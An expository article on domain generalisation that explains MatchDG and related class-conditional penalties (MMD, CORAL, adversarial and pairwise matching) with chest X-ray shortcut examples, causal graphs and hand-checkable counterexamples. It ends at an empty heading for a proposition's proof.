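# Matching same-class examples across domains: MatchDG and related penalties for domain generalisation

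## Domain generalisation and penalties on a representation

Domain generalisation means training a classifier on data from several domains, such as different hospitals or drawing styles, so that it also works on a domain absent from training. Ordinary training often fails because a classifier can learn a feature that predicts the label only in the training domains. Some methods address this by adding a penalty to the training loss when the network's representation, its internal description of an input, varies with the domain in some unwanted way. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) proposed one such method, MatchDG, in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*. It makes the representations of inputs from different domains more similar when those inputs seem to come from the same underlying object.

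Mahajan and colleagues also built a test case to show this failure. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three sources, NIH, ChexPert and RSNA. In the training sources, they moved every image without pneumonia down by a fixed distance, so that lower lungs meant "no pneumonia". They did not shift the test images. Ordinary training on NIH and ChexPert reached about 80% accuracy on those two sources but 55.1% on RSNA, where guessing gives 50%. Some of that drop occurs because the RSNA images are harder, since training on RSNA itself gave only 73.8%. The shift in the training images probably explains the remaining gap of almost 19 points.

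Similar shortcuts also arise naturally. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from different hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of the two an image came from in over 99.9% of cases, and the hospital was a good predictor of the diagnosis. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an area under the curve (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana.

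To check the explanation, Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that only the pneumonia rates of the two hospitals differed. A roughly tenfold difference raised the score on the training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on X-rays with a box blacked out over the lungs. The networks still got an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model using only birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray.

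### Stable and spurious features

Each example has an input x, a label y and a domain D. The earlier layers of a network compute a vector Φ(x), called the representation, and a classifier head h turns that vector into a prediction, so the whole classifier is h(Φ(x)). The split between Φ and h can be made after any layer. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training mentioned above, pools the examples from all domains and minimises the average loss, ignoring which domain each example came from.

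A stable feature, x_c, is a property of the input that has the same relation to the label in every domain. A cloudy patch in the lung is a plausible example. A spurious feature, x_a, such as the height of the lungs in the picture, predicts the label in the training domains but may not in others.

A single pooled dataset gives no way to tell these two kinds of feature apart, because both predict the label. Differences between domains can help, as *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with cows photographed on green pasture 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in another. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong in both domains, but the difference in its strength suggests that it may not hold on a beach. Shuffling the two sets of photographs together hides that difference.

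Their small regression example shows why more data does not rescue ERM. Let X₁ cause Y, and let Y cause X₂:

- X₁ is random noise with variance σ²
- Y is X₁ plus fresh noise with variance σ²
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1

The value of σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains. When both variables are used, the best-fitting weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. X₂ therefore gets 10/11 of the weight in the first domain and 20/21 in the second, and a pooled fit also puts almost all the weight on X₂. This is the correct solution for ERM, which minimises training error, because X₂ is the better predictor in those domains. But the same fit predicts very badly in a new domain where something else sets X₂.

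### Adding a penalty

The methods in this family change the training objective to

$$\min_{h,\Phi}\ \sum_{d=1}^{m} L_d\big(h(\Phi(x)),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\cdot \mathrm{Penalty}(\Phi)$$

Here m is the number of training domains and L_d is the classification loss on domain d. The penalty is computed from the training examples, their labels and their domains. It is zero when Φ satisfies a chosen invariance condition and grows as Φ departs from it. Methods differ almost only in which condition they choose and how they estimate the departure from it.

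The penalty weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the classification loss. At λ = 0 the objective is ERM. With a small λ, the network keeps a spurious feature whenever that feature lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the weighted penalty. With a large λ, the network comes closer to satisfying the condition but is less accurate on the training domains, and it will drop any feature that violates the condition, even if the feature is useful.

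A strong enough penalty can lead to a useless solution. If Φ maps every image to the same vector, its output is identical across domains but contains no information about the label. Mahajan and colleagues point out that a constant Φ also reduces their matching penalty to zero, which is why the objective has to keep the classification loss.

### Conditional independence and causal graphs

The invariance conditions are statements about conditional independence. Two variables A and B are independent given C, written A ⊥ B | C, when learning B adds no information about A once C is known. This means that P(a, b | c) = P(a | c) · P(b | c) for every value c that can occur. The unconditional statement A ⊥ B means that knowing B gives no information about A when nothing else is known.

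A causal graph is a compact way to work out which of these statements should hold. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect, and the arrows never form a loop. Suppose, purely for illustration, that age affects the risk of both pneumonia and heart failure, that each illness causes breathlessness, and that breathlessness leads to a referral for an X-ray. This graph contains all three of the patterns that matter:

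- **Chain:** pneumonia → breathlessness → referral. Pneumonia and referral are related, but for someone who knows whether the patient is breathless, pneumonia adds nothing about the referral. Conditioning on the middle node blocks the path.
- **Fork:** pneumonia ← age → heart failure. The two illnesses go together because both follow age. Among patients of the same age this link disappears, so conditioning on the middle node again blocks the path.
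- **Collider:** pneumonia → breathlessness ← heart failure. This path is blocked to begin with, and conditioning on the middle node *opens* it. If a patient is breathless and does not have heart failure, pneumonia becomes more likely.

Conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the path. The two illnesses are therefore related in a dataset of only referred patients, even at a fixed age.

The general rule is d-separation. A set of variables C blocks a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle node is in C, or a collider such that neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in C. If C blocks every path between A and B, then A ⊥ B | C. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, review the theorem that justifies this rule. Every independence the rule implies holds in every probability distribution that fits the graph, and any independence it does not imply fails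 in at least one of them. An open path therefore allows dependence but does not guarantee it, because two effects may cancel in a particular dataset.

This gives a recipe for designing penalties, which Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) set out in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Draw the graph for the data, read off the independence statements that the stable features satisfy, and penalise Φ for violating the same statements. The answer depends on the graph:

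- If the domain influences which stable features occur, and those features alone determine the label, the graph is the chain D → x_c → Y. Then Y ⊥ D | x_c.
- If the disease shapes the stable features and also decides which hospital the patient goes to, the graph is the fork D ← Y → x_c. Then x_c ⊥ D | Y.
- If the domain and the stable features meet only in the finished image x, the graph has the collider D → x ← x_c. Then x_c ⊥ D, with nothing held fixed.

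### Three invariance conditions

Putting Φ in place of x_c in those statements gives the three conditions that most penalties aim at.

| Condition | Statement | What must be equal in every domain |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal invariance | Φ ⊥ D | The distribution of Φ |
| Class-conditional invariance | Φ ⊥ D ∣ Y | The distribution of Φ within each class |
| IRM condition | Y ⊥ D ∣ Φ | The probability of each label, given Φ |

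The last is named after invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues. IRM enforces a weaker version, in which only the *average* label given Φ must be the same in every domain. If the label is 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a 1, so the two versions are equivalent.

To see how the conditions differ, shrink Φ to a single binary feature and take two hospitals. Half of the patients at hospital A have pneumonia and one fifth of those at hospital B do. A difference of this kind, in how common each class is, goes by the name of label shift. Here is a feature with marginal invariance:

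| Marginal invariance | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Φ = 1 among all patients | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Φ = 1 among patients with pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Φ = 1 among patients without pneumonia | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pneumonia among patients with Φ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Pneumonia among patients with Φ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Only the top row matches. At hospital B it comes out as 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.50, so the value of Φ on its own is no help in guessing the hospital. For class-conditional invariance the second and third rows have to match instead:

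| Class-conditional invariance | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Φ = 1 among all patients | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Φ = 1 among patients with pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Φ = 1 among patients without pneumonia | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pneumonia among patients with Φ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Pneumonia among patients with Φ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

This feature behaves like a medical test with the same error rates at both hospitals. A positive result still means something different at each, because pneumonia is rarer at B. The IRM condition concerns exactly that meaning, in the bottom two rows:

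| IRM condition | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Φ = 1 among all patients | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Φ = 1 among patients with pneumonia | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Φ = 1 among patients without pneumonia | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Pneumonia among patients with Φ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pneumonia among patients with Φ = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Now Φ is four times as common at A, yet one head h, predicting 0.60 or 0.10, is right at both hospitals.

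Label shift prevents the second table from satisfying all three conditions. If pneumonia were equally common at both hospitals, equal rates of Φ within each class would imply equal overall rates of Φ and, by Bayes' rule, equal probabilities of pneumonia given Φ. A constant Φ always has marginal and class-conditional invariance, but it meets the IRM condition only when there is no label shift, because the best head on a constant Φ predicts the local pneumonia rate.

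### Choosing λ without the test domain

The test domain stands for a hospital that nobody has seen yet, so training cannot use its data. If its labelled images were available, it would make sense to train on them. If only its unlabelled images were available, that would be a separate problem, called domain adaptation. Tuning cannot use the test hospital's data either, because trying twenty values of λ and keeping the one that scores best on that hospital uses its labels.

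That makes λ hard to set. Choosing it to minimise the training objective would always give λ = 0, because the penalty is never negative. Machine learning researchers usually choose such settings with a validation set of labelled examples held back from training. But images held back from the training hospitals contain the same shifted lungs, so a network that relies on the shift scores well on them, and the comparison tends to favour a λ too small to prevent that reliance. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) identifies this as a major reason why validation and test accuracy often disagree.

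Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters (settings such as λ that training does not fit) is incomplete. They compared three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** pools held-back examples from all the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains on all but one of the training domains, scores the result on the one left out, and repeats this for each.
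- **Oracle selection** uses the test domain itself. They report it for comparison and do not accept it as a valid benchmark.

The choice of rule can decide whether a method appears to work at all. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain, they found these accuracies:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
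| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM leads by almost 12 points with oracle selection but has no lead under training-domain validation. Mahajan and colleagues tuned only on the training domains, apart from some results they mark as exceptions. The λ they selected for MatchDG ranged from 0.01 in some runs on PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, to 50 on the chest X-rays, so there is evidently no default value to rely on.

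Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates testing on a new domain, but it helps only if the training domains differ from one another in the way the test domain will differ from them. In the X-ray example they do not. The lungs sit lower in the pneumonia-free images at every training hospital, so a model that relies on this shortcut also scores well on the hospital left out. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested a rule of this type on 14 unseen domains. The rule shortlisted 16 of 64 configurations by pooled validation and then picked the one with the best and steadiest leave-one-domain-out scores. It gained an average of 0.097 percentage points over pooled validation alone, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960, and did worse on nine of the 14 domains. The experiment varied ordinary settings such as learning rate and dropout, so it is only indirect evidence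 about λ.

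## Penalties that match each class's distribution across domains

Early penalties for domain generalisation encouraged marginal invariance, which means that an example's domain cannot be predicted from Φ alone. This conflicts with accuracy whenever one domain has a higher proportion of positives than another. Most later methods therefore compare the domains one class at a time.

### The cost of marginal invariance under label shift

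Suppose positives make up 50% of one domain and 80% of another. If Φ has the same distribution in both, so does any prediction computed from Φ, and the classifier marks the same share p of examples as positive in each. Where the true share is q, its error rate is at least |p − q|. For example, a classifier that marks 65% as positive where only 50% are positive has at least 15% false positives. The two error rates therefore satisfy

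$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\ \ge\ |p-0.5|+|p-0.8|\ \ge\ 0.3$$

and at least one of them is 15% or more. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound for demographic groups, which play the part of domains here. A classifier can reach it exactly, by being right about everything in the first domain and missing 30 of every 80 positives in the second.

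In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of images from one hospital system and 1.2% from the other were labelled as pneumonia. Under exact marginal invariance, a classifier's error rates on the two systems must therefore sum to at least 0.330. Always predicting "no pneumonia" also satisfies marginal invariance and gives a sum of 0.354, so an invariant classifier that uses the image can lower the sum by at most 0.024.

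*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) has a related theorem that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. Its bound is much looser, with a floor of only about 0.037 in the 50% and 80% example, but it also covers representations that are only partly invariant. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) has a sharper bound for that case, which subtracts the remaining total variation distance between the two distributions of Φ. At a distance of 0.1, the floor of 0.3 becomes 0.2. A moderate λ therefore reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

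Zhao and colleagues also trained a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns features that make it hard for a second network to identify the domain, to transfer digit recognition from one dataset to another. Accuracy on the new dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the original one kept rising. This is consistent with the theorem, since the datasets have different class frequencies, as it requires. But their images also differ in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the class frequencies caused the decline.

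Marginal matching can fail even when the classes are equally common in every domain. In an example from the same paper, x lies between −1 and 0 in one domain, with the positives above −1/2, and between 1 and 2 in the other, with the positives below 3/2. Adding 1 to x in the first domain and subtracting 1 in the second gives both domains the same distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. But the positives now fill the upper half in the first domain and the lower half in the second, so any classifier is wrong about each point in exactly one domain, and its two error rates sum to 1. The classification loss would penalise this mapping if both domains had labels, but in domain adaptation the new domain has none, so nothing in the objective penalises it.

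### Holding the class fixed

Class-conditional invariance, Φ ⊥ D | Y, removes the conflict between invariance and accuracy. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, point out that a perfect classifier always satisfies it but violates marginal invariance under label shift. They also prove an upper bound on the error. If Φ has the same distribution within each class in two domains, then for any classifier built on Φ, each class's error rate is the same in both domains. The overall error in a domain is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each class is. So if no class has an error rate above 10%, neither domain's overall error exceeds 10%, whatever its mix of classes.

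The bound is only useful when the worst class is classified well. A constant Φ fails this condition, since a classifier built on it gets at least one class entirely wrong. The guarantee also applies to an unseen domain only if each class's distribution under Φ is the same there as in the training domains, and a penalty can measure this match only among the training domains.

Adding a marginal penalty does not help. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) describes matching each class's distribution and matching the overall distribution as mutually exclusive under label shift. With two classes, let f₁ and f₀ be the distributions of Φ for positives and negatives, the same in both domains. If positives make up 50% of one domain and 80% of the other, the overall distributions of Φ are 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₀ and 0.8f₁ + 0.2f₀. These are equal only if f₁ = f₀, in which case Φ carries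 no information about the label.

Even after class-conditional matching, label shift changes the probability of the label given Φ, as it did for the two hospitals in the earlier example. Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, acknowledge this but argue that the effect is small when Φ predicts the label well. The hospital example supports their argument. Φ was 1 for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, and the probability of pneumonia given Φ = 1 dropped from 0.80 to 0.50. If those rates had been 99% and 1%, the probability would have dropped only from 0.99 to 0.96, and the predicted class would have stayed the same.

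Matching within classes predates these theorems. Gong and colleagues proposed it for domain adaptation in 2016. They had no labels in the new domain, so they matched overall distributions while estimating that domain's class frequencies. Li and colleagues note that this achieves class-wise invariance only under assumptions that cannot be tested. Also in 2016, Ghifary and colleagues published scatter component analysis, which Mahajan and colleagues list among the class-conditional methods. Li's group calls it a marginal method, which seems more exact because it compares whole domains and uses labels in a separate term that draws each class together and moves different classes apart. In domain generalisation, every training domain has labels, so a penalty can compare the classes directly.

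### Class-wise MMD

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel k(z, w), a function that scores how similar two vectors are. The kernel is equivalent to mapping each vector z to a longer vector ψ(z) and taking inner products there. MMD is the distance between the average ψ in one domain and the average ψ in the other. The class-wise version, C-MMD, sums its square over classes and pairs of domains:

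$$\mathrm{Penalty}_{\text{C-MMD}}=\sum_{y}\sum_{d<d'}\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\Phi(x))\mid d,y\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\Phi(x))\mid d',y\big]\Big\|^2$$

Expanding the square leaves only kernel values. If z and z′ are independent draws of Φ for class y in domain d, and w and w′ are draws for the same class in domain d′, each term equals

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,w)$$

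For a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, this is zero exactly when the two distributions agree.

Li and colleagues used nearly the same quantity in 2018. For each class, they averaged the squared distance between each domain's mean ψ and the mean over all domains. With two domains, this average is a quarter of the squared MMD. They used it to learn a linear transformation of kernel features rather than a deep network. Mahajan and colleagues built the version for deep networks by taking the MMD penalty from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's code library, and computing it separately within each class.

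A minibatch, the small sample of examples used for one training step, must contain several examples of a class from at least two domains. This becomes harder as the number of class-domain combinations grows. Three training domains and seven classes, as in PACS, make 21 combinations, so a random batch of 128 images has about six of each. Ten digits at five rotation angles make 50 combinations. A batch of the same size then has fewer than three images of each on average, and about one combination in 13 is empty. An empty combination contributes nothing to the penalty at that step, and one with two or three images gives a very noisy estimate.

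Small classes are a problem even with the full dataset, because the penalty can overfit their few examples. Li and colleagues added a term that pools the classes, after reweighting each domain so that its classes count equally. The pooled comparison uses many more examples, and label shift does not affect it, but it can miss differences between domains if opposite shifts in two classes cancel.

### Matching means and covariances

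Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares summary statistics and needs no kernel. Its class-conditional form, C-CORAL, uses the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of Φ for each class in each domain:

$$\mathrm{Penalty}_{\text{C-CORAL}}=\sum_{y}\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\|\mu_{d,y}-\mu_{d',y}\|^2+\|\Sigma_{d,y}-\Sigma_{d',y}\|_F^2\Big)$$

The subscript F means that the squared differences are summed over all entries of the matrix. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) uses this penalty but averages it over pairs of neighbouring domains in a list, so five domains need four comparisons instead of ten.

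C-CORAL takes little compute, but it detects only differences in means and covariances. For example, a feature that equals −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same mean (0) and variance (1) as a standard normal variable, so the penalty between them is zero. MMD with a Gaussian kernel would detect the difference.

The covariance term also needs more data than the mean term. Estimating any spread takes at least two examples of a class from a domain. When Φ has 100 coordinates, as in a small synthetic test by Mahajan and colleagues, each covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries. Six images are too few to estimate these entries well, so much of the measured difference between two domains is sampling noise.

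Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of matching works in a simplified model, where the input is a linear mixture of stable and spurious features. Within each class, the stable features have the same normal distribution in every domain, while the covariances of the spurious features vary partly at random. In each round, their algorithm takes a new group of domains and keeps the largest set of directions whose class-conditional covariances match. A spurious direction may match by chance in a few domains but is unlikely to match again in new ones, so the number of domains needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The proof does not cover C-CORAL, which uses all domains at once and fits the labels at the same time.

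### An adversary for each class

An adversarial penalty replaces a formula for distance with a network, the discriminator, that tries to identify the domain from Φ. If it fails, Φ presumably contains little information about the domain. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, train a separate discriminator for each class. Later papers usually call the method CDANN. Given Φ(x), the discriminator for class y produces one probability per domain, and training solves

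$$\min_{\Phi}\ \max_{\{D_y\}}\ \sum_{y}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_y^{(d)}(\Phi(x))\mid d,y\big]$$

together with the usual classification loss. The discriminators raise this sum by recognising domains, and Φ lowers it by making the domains hard to tell apart. For a fixed Φ, the best discriminator gives each domain a probability proportional to the density of Φ(x) there. Substituting that solution turns the sum for one class into −m log m plus m times the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the m domains. Against ideal discriminators, then, Φ reaches the minimum only when the class has the same distribution in every domain.

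In practice, a gradient reversal layer sits between Φ and the discriminators. It leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, so a single training step updates the discriminators to reduce their loss and Φ to increase it.

CDANN also has a discriminator for all classes together, with examples weighted so that every class counts equally within each domain. In a hospital with 1,000 images, 100 of them showing pneumonia, a pneumonia image gets weight 1000/(2 × 100) = 5 and any other image gets about 0.56, so both classes have a total weight of 500. According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), the method needs two more classifiers than there are classes, which makes nine for PACS. Vuong (2025), in *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning*, describes a simpler variant with a single discriminator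 that receives the label as an extra input.

A single batch matters less here than for MMD or CORAL, because the discriminators' weights accumulate information over many batches. The total number of examples still matters, because a discriminator for a rare class can memorise which domain each of its few images came from, and training then changes Φ to remove accidental details of those images. Li and colleagues give this as the reason for the pooled discriminator. Their results on rotated digits, with 80 to 160 training images per class and domain, fit this explanation. On digits turned by 90°, the class-wise discriminators alone reached 80.1%, an ordinary marginal adversary reached 83.0%, and the pooled discriminator reached 84.0%, both alone and combined with the class-wise ones. On the sketches in PACS, however, the class-wise discriminators did better than the pooled one.

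Weak discriminators cause the opposite problem, because the penalty looks small whenever they fail to find a difference, even if one exists. Vuong raises the case where a class consists of several clusters and adversarial training aligns only some of them. Adversaries are also harder to tune. For their synthetic test, Mahajan and colleagues searched three values of λ for C-MMD but 80 settings for CDANN, whose grid also covered the number of discriminator steps and the weight of a gradient penalty.

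The similarly named conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) aligns Φ together with the network's own predicted labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that label shift is still a problem for CDAN by extending the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues to this method and to any number of classes.

### Distances between same-class pairs

Motiian, Piccirilli and colleagues (2017), in *Unified Deep Supervised Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, started from a problem in which estimating a distribution is hopeless: a new domain with as little as one labelled image per class. Their method, classification and contrastive semantic alignment (CCSA), measures distances between individual examples instead. For two examples from different domains, it adds

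$$\tfrac12\|\Phi(x_i)-\Phi(x_j)\|^2\ \ \text{if } y_i=y_j,\qquad \tfrac12\max\big(0,\ c-\|\Phi(x_i)-\Phi(x_j)\|\big)^2\ \ \text{if } y_i\ne y_j$$

Same-class examples move together, and examples of different classes move apart until their distance reaches the margin c. For domain generalisation, the method sums these terms over every pair of training domains.

A batch is useful if it contains just one example of a class from each of two domains, and a single rare image can be paired with every image of its class in the other domains. But the number of pairs can become a problem, since 100 images of a class in each of three domains give 30,000 cross-domain pairs for that class alone. Motiian and colleagues suggest choosing pairs at random when there are too many.

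*Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) rewrites the CCSA loss as a graph whose nodes are examples and whose edges join the pairs in the loss. From this angle, the main decision in designing a pair penalty is which edges to draw. Mahajan and colleagues express the same decision as a match function Ω, equal to 1 for pairs to be pulled together and 0 for all others:

$$\mathrm{Penalty}_{\text{match}}=\sum_{\Omega(j,k)=1,\ d\ne d'}\mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(x_j^{(d)}),\,\Phi(x_k^{(d')})\big)$$

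In RandMatch, Ω pairs examples at random within a class. Mahajan and colleagues credit the idea to Motiian's group, but RandMatch has no term for separating the classes and relies on the classification loss instead.

### What random pairs penalise

Pair distances look like a cheap substitute for comparing two distributions, but they measure something else. Let Z be the representation of a random example of a class in one domain, with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁. Let W be the representation of an independently chosen example of that class in another domain, with mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂. Their difference is

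$$Z-W=(\mu_1-\mu_2)+(Z-\mu_1)-(W-\mu_2)$$

Squaring this produces three squared terms and some cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because Z and W deviate from their means independently. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\|Z-W\|^2=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_2$$

where the trace, tr, adds up the variances of the coordinates. With one coordinate, means of 1 and 3, and variances of 1 and 1, the result is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Only the 4 comes from a difference between the class means. The other 2 would remain if the domains were identical, and the network can remove it only by shrinking the class towards a point.

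Here is how the penalties compare for normally distributed features, with the kernel exp(−(z − w)²/2) for MMD:

| Means | Variances | Random pairs | C-CORAL | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.73 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row has perfect class-conditional invariance, and only random pairing penalises it. Using plain distance instead of squared distance changes the numbers but not this conclusion, because the average distance is still zero only when both classes are at the same point.

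Some shrinkage may be harmless, because a classifier does not need to preserve all the variation within a class. But the penalty can also be larger for a stable feature than for a spurious one. For example, a stable feature might have mean 2 and variance 1 in both domains, while a spurious one has means 1.5 and 2.5 and variance 0.1. The random-pairing penalty is then 2 for the stable feature and 1.2 for the spurious one, so if both were equally useful for predicting the label, the network would reach a lower loss by dropping the stable one. Squared MMD penalises the spurious feature more, with values of 0 for the stable feature and 0.62 for the spurious one.

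Using more pairs does not solve this. Averaging over all possible pairs gives a more precise estimate of the same quantity, 6 in the first row. MMD and the mean term of C-CORAL average the examples first and then measure one distance. Even so, small batches bring part of the variance back. If the two means are estimated from n examples each, the expected squared distance between them is

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_2}{n}$$

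For the first row, this is 6 at n = 1, 4.33 at n = 6 and 4.06 at n = 32. The same formula holds for the simplest estimate of squared MMD, with ψ(Φ) in place of Φ, so with one example per class and domain, C-MMD is the same as random pairing in the kernel's feature space. Leaving out each example's comparison with itself removes this bias but requires at least two examples of the class from each domain.

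Shrinking Φ also reduces most of these penalties without making the domains any more alike. Halving every coordinate of Φ cuts the squared pair distances to a quarter, and a linear head with doubled weights still makes the same predictions. The mean term of C-CORAL also falls to a quarter, and its covariance term falls to a sixteenth. MMD with a fixed kernel goes to zero if Φ keeps shrinking. An ideal discriminator would be unaffected, because rescaling does not hide any information. The margin in CCSA discourages shrinking, because shrinking also moves examples of different classes closer together. RandMatch has no margin, so it depends on something else, such as weight decay (which penalises large weights), to keep the scale of Φ from collapsing.

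## How a representation can pass the class-conditional test and still fail

A representation can satisfy class-conditional invariance across all training domains and still fail in a new one. Mahajan and colleagues show this with an example small enough to check by hand.

### A two-dimensional counterexample

Each input has two coordinates:

$$x_1=x_c+\alpha,\qquad x_2=\alpha$$

Here x_c is the stable feature and α is a constant that differs between domains. The label is 1 when x_c ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Within each class, x_c is uniform over the ranges in this table, and adding α gives the ranges of x₁:

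| Domain | α | x_c, positives | x_c, negatives | x₁, positives | x₁, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

From the first training domain to the second, x_c drops by 1 in both classes while α rises by 1. These changes cancel in x₁, so Φ = x₁ satisfies class-conditional invariance exactly. A threshold of 1.5 on x₁ classifies every training example correctly. Φ also meets the IRM condition, because x₁ determines the label the same way in both domains.

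In the test domain, α is 0 and x₁ equals x_c. The positives are now spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only the quarter above the threshold of 1.5 are classified correctly. All the negatives are still classified correctly. With equally common classes, the accuracy is (25% + 100%)/2 = 62.5%.

A better threshold would help only a little. The lowest one that makes no training errors is 1, which gives 75% test accuracy. Test positives with x₁ between 0 and 1 fall in the same range as the training negatives, so no head on x₁ alone can classify all three domains correctly. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, prove more generally that a head optimal in every domain exists only if Φ keeps all the information in x about the stable features.

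The representation x₁ − x₂ recovers x_c and gives 100% accuracy in all three domains, but it violates class-conditional invariance. The mean of x_c differs by 1 between the training domains in each class, so the C-CORAL penalty is 2 for x_c and 0 for x₁. A larger λ therefore favours x₁ over x_c, even though x_c is the correct representation.

A network can often construct an exact cancellation like this one. Suppose x_c drops by some other amount s in both classes while α rises by 1. Then x_c + sα has the same distribution within each class in both domains, and the network can compute it as x₁ + (s − 1)x₂. This combination equals x_c only when s = 0, that is, when the distribution of x_c within each class does not change.

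The example also violates the MatchDG algorithm's assumption that inputs of the same class are closer in their stable features than inputs of different classes. Mahajan and colleagues fix this by moving every x_c a distance κ > 1.5 further from zero and increasing both training values of α by κ. The distributions of x₁ still match. If the test ranges move outwards in the same way, a threshold halfway between the training classes still gives 62.5%, although some lower thresholds would now work in every domain.

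Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, describe a different failure, which they call over-matching. In one training domain, inputs lie between 0 and 2, with the positives in the lower half. In the other, they lie between 3 and 5, with the positives in the upper half. Their representation Φ leaves the first domain unchanged. In the second, it subtracts 2 from inputs up to 4 and maps any larger x to 5 − x, which reverses the order of the upper half. Both classes now match across the domains, and a threshold at 1 makes no errors.

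This Φ has a break at 4, the boundary between the classes. If a new domain matches the second one but with every input 0.1 lower, a tenth of the positives fall below the break and are classified as negative. A tenth of the negatives also fall below 3, and they are classified as positive if Φ subtracts 2 there as well. The error is then 10%, even though a threshold at 3.9 on the input would make no errors.

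Shui and colleagues also bound the error in a new domain, averaged equally over the classes:

$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \text{mean training error}+\kappa_\Phi+C_\Phi\,\epsilon$$

Here κ_Φ is the largest class-conditional distance between training domains after Φ is applied. Before Φ is applied, ε is the distance between the test inputs of each class and those of the nearest training domain. Both are total variation distances. The factor C_Φ lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 for any non-constant deterministic Φ. In the two-dimensional example, x₂ is 0 for every test input and 1 or 2 for every training input, so ε = 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%.

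### Proposition 1 and its proof

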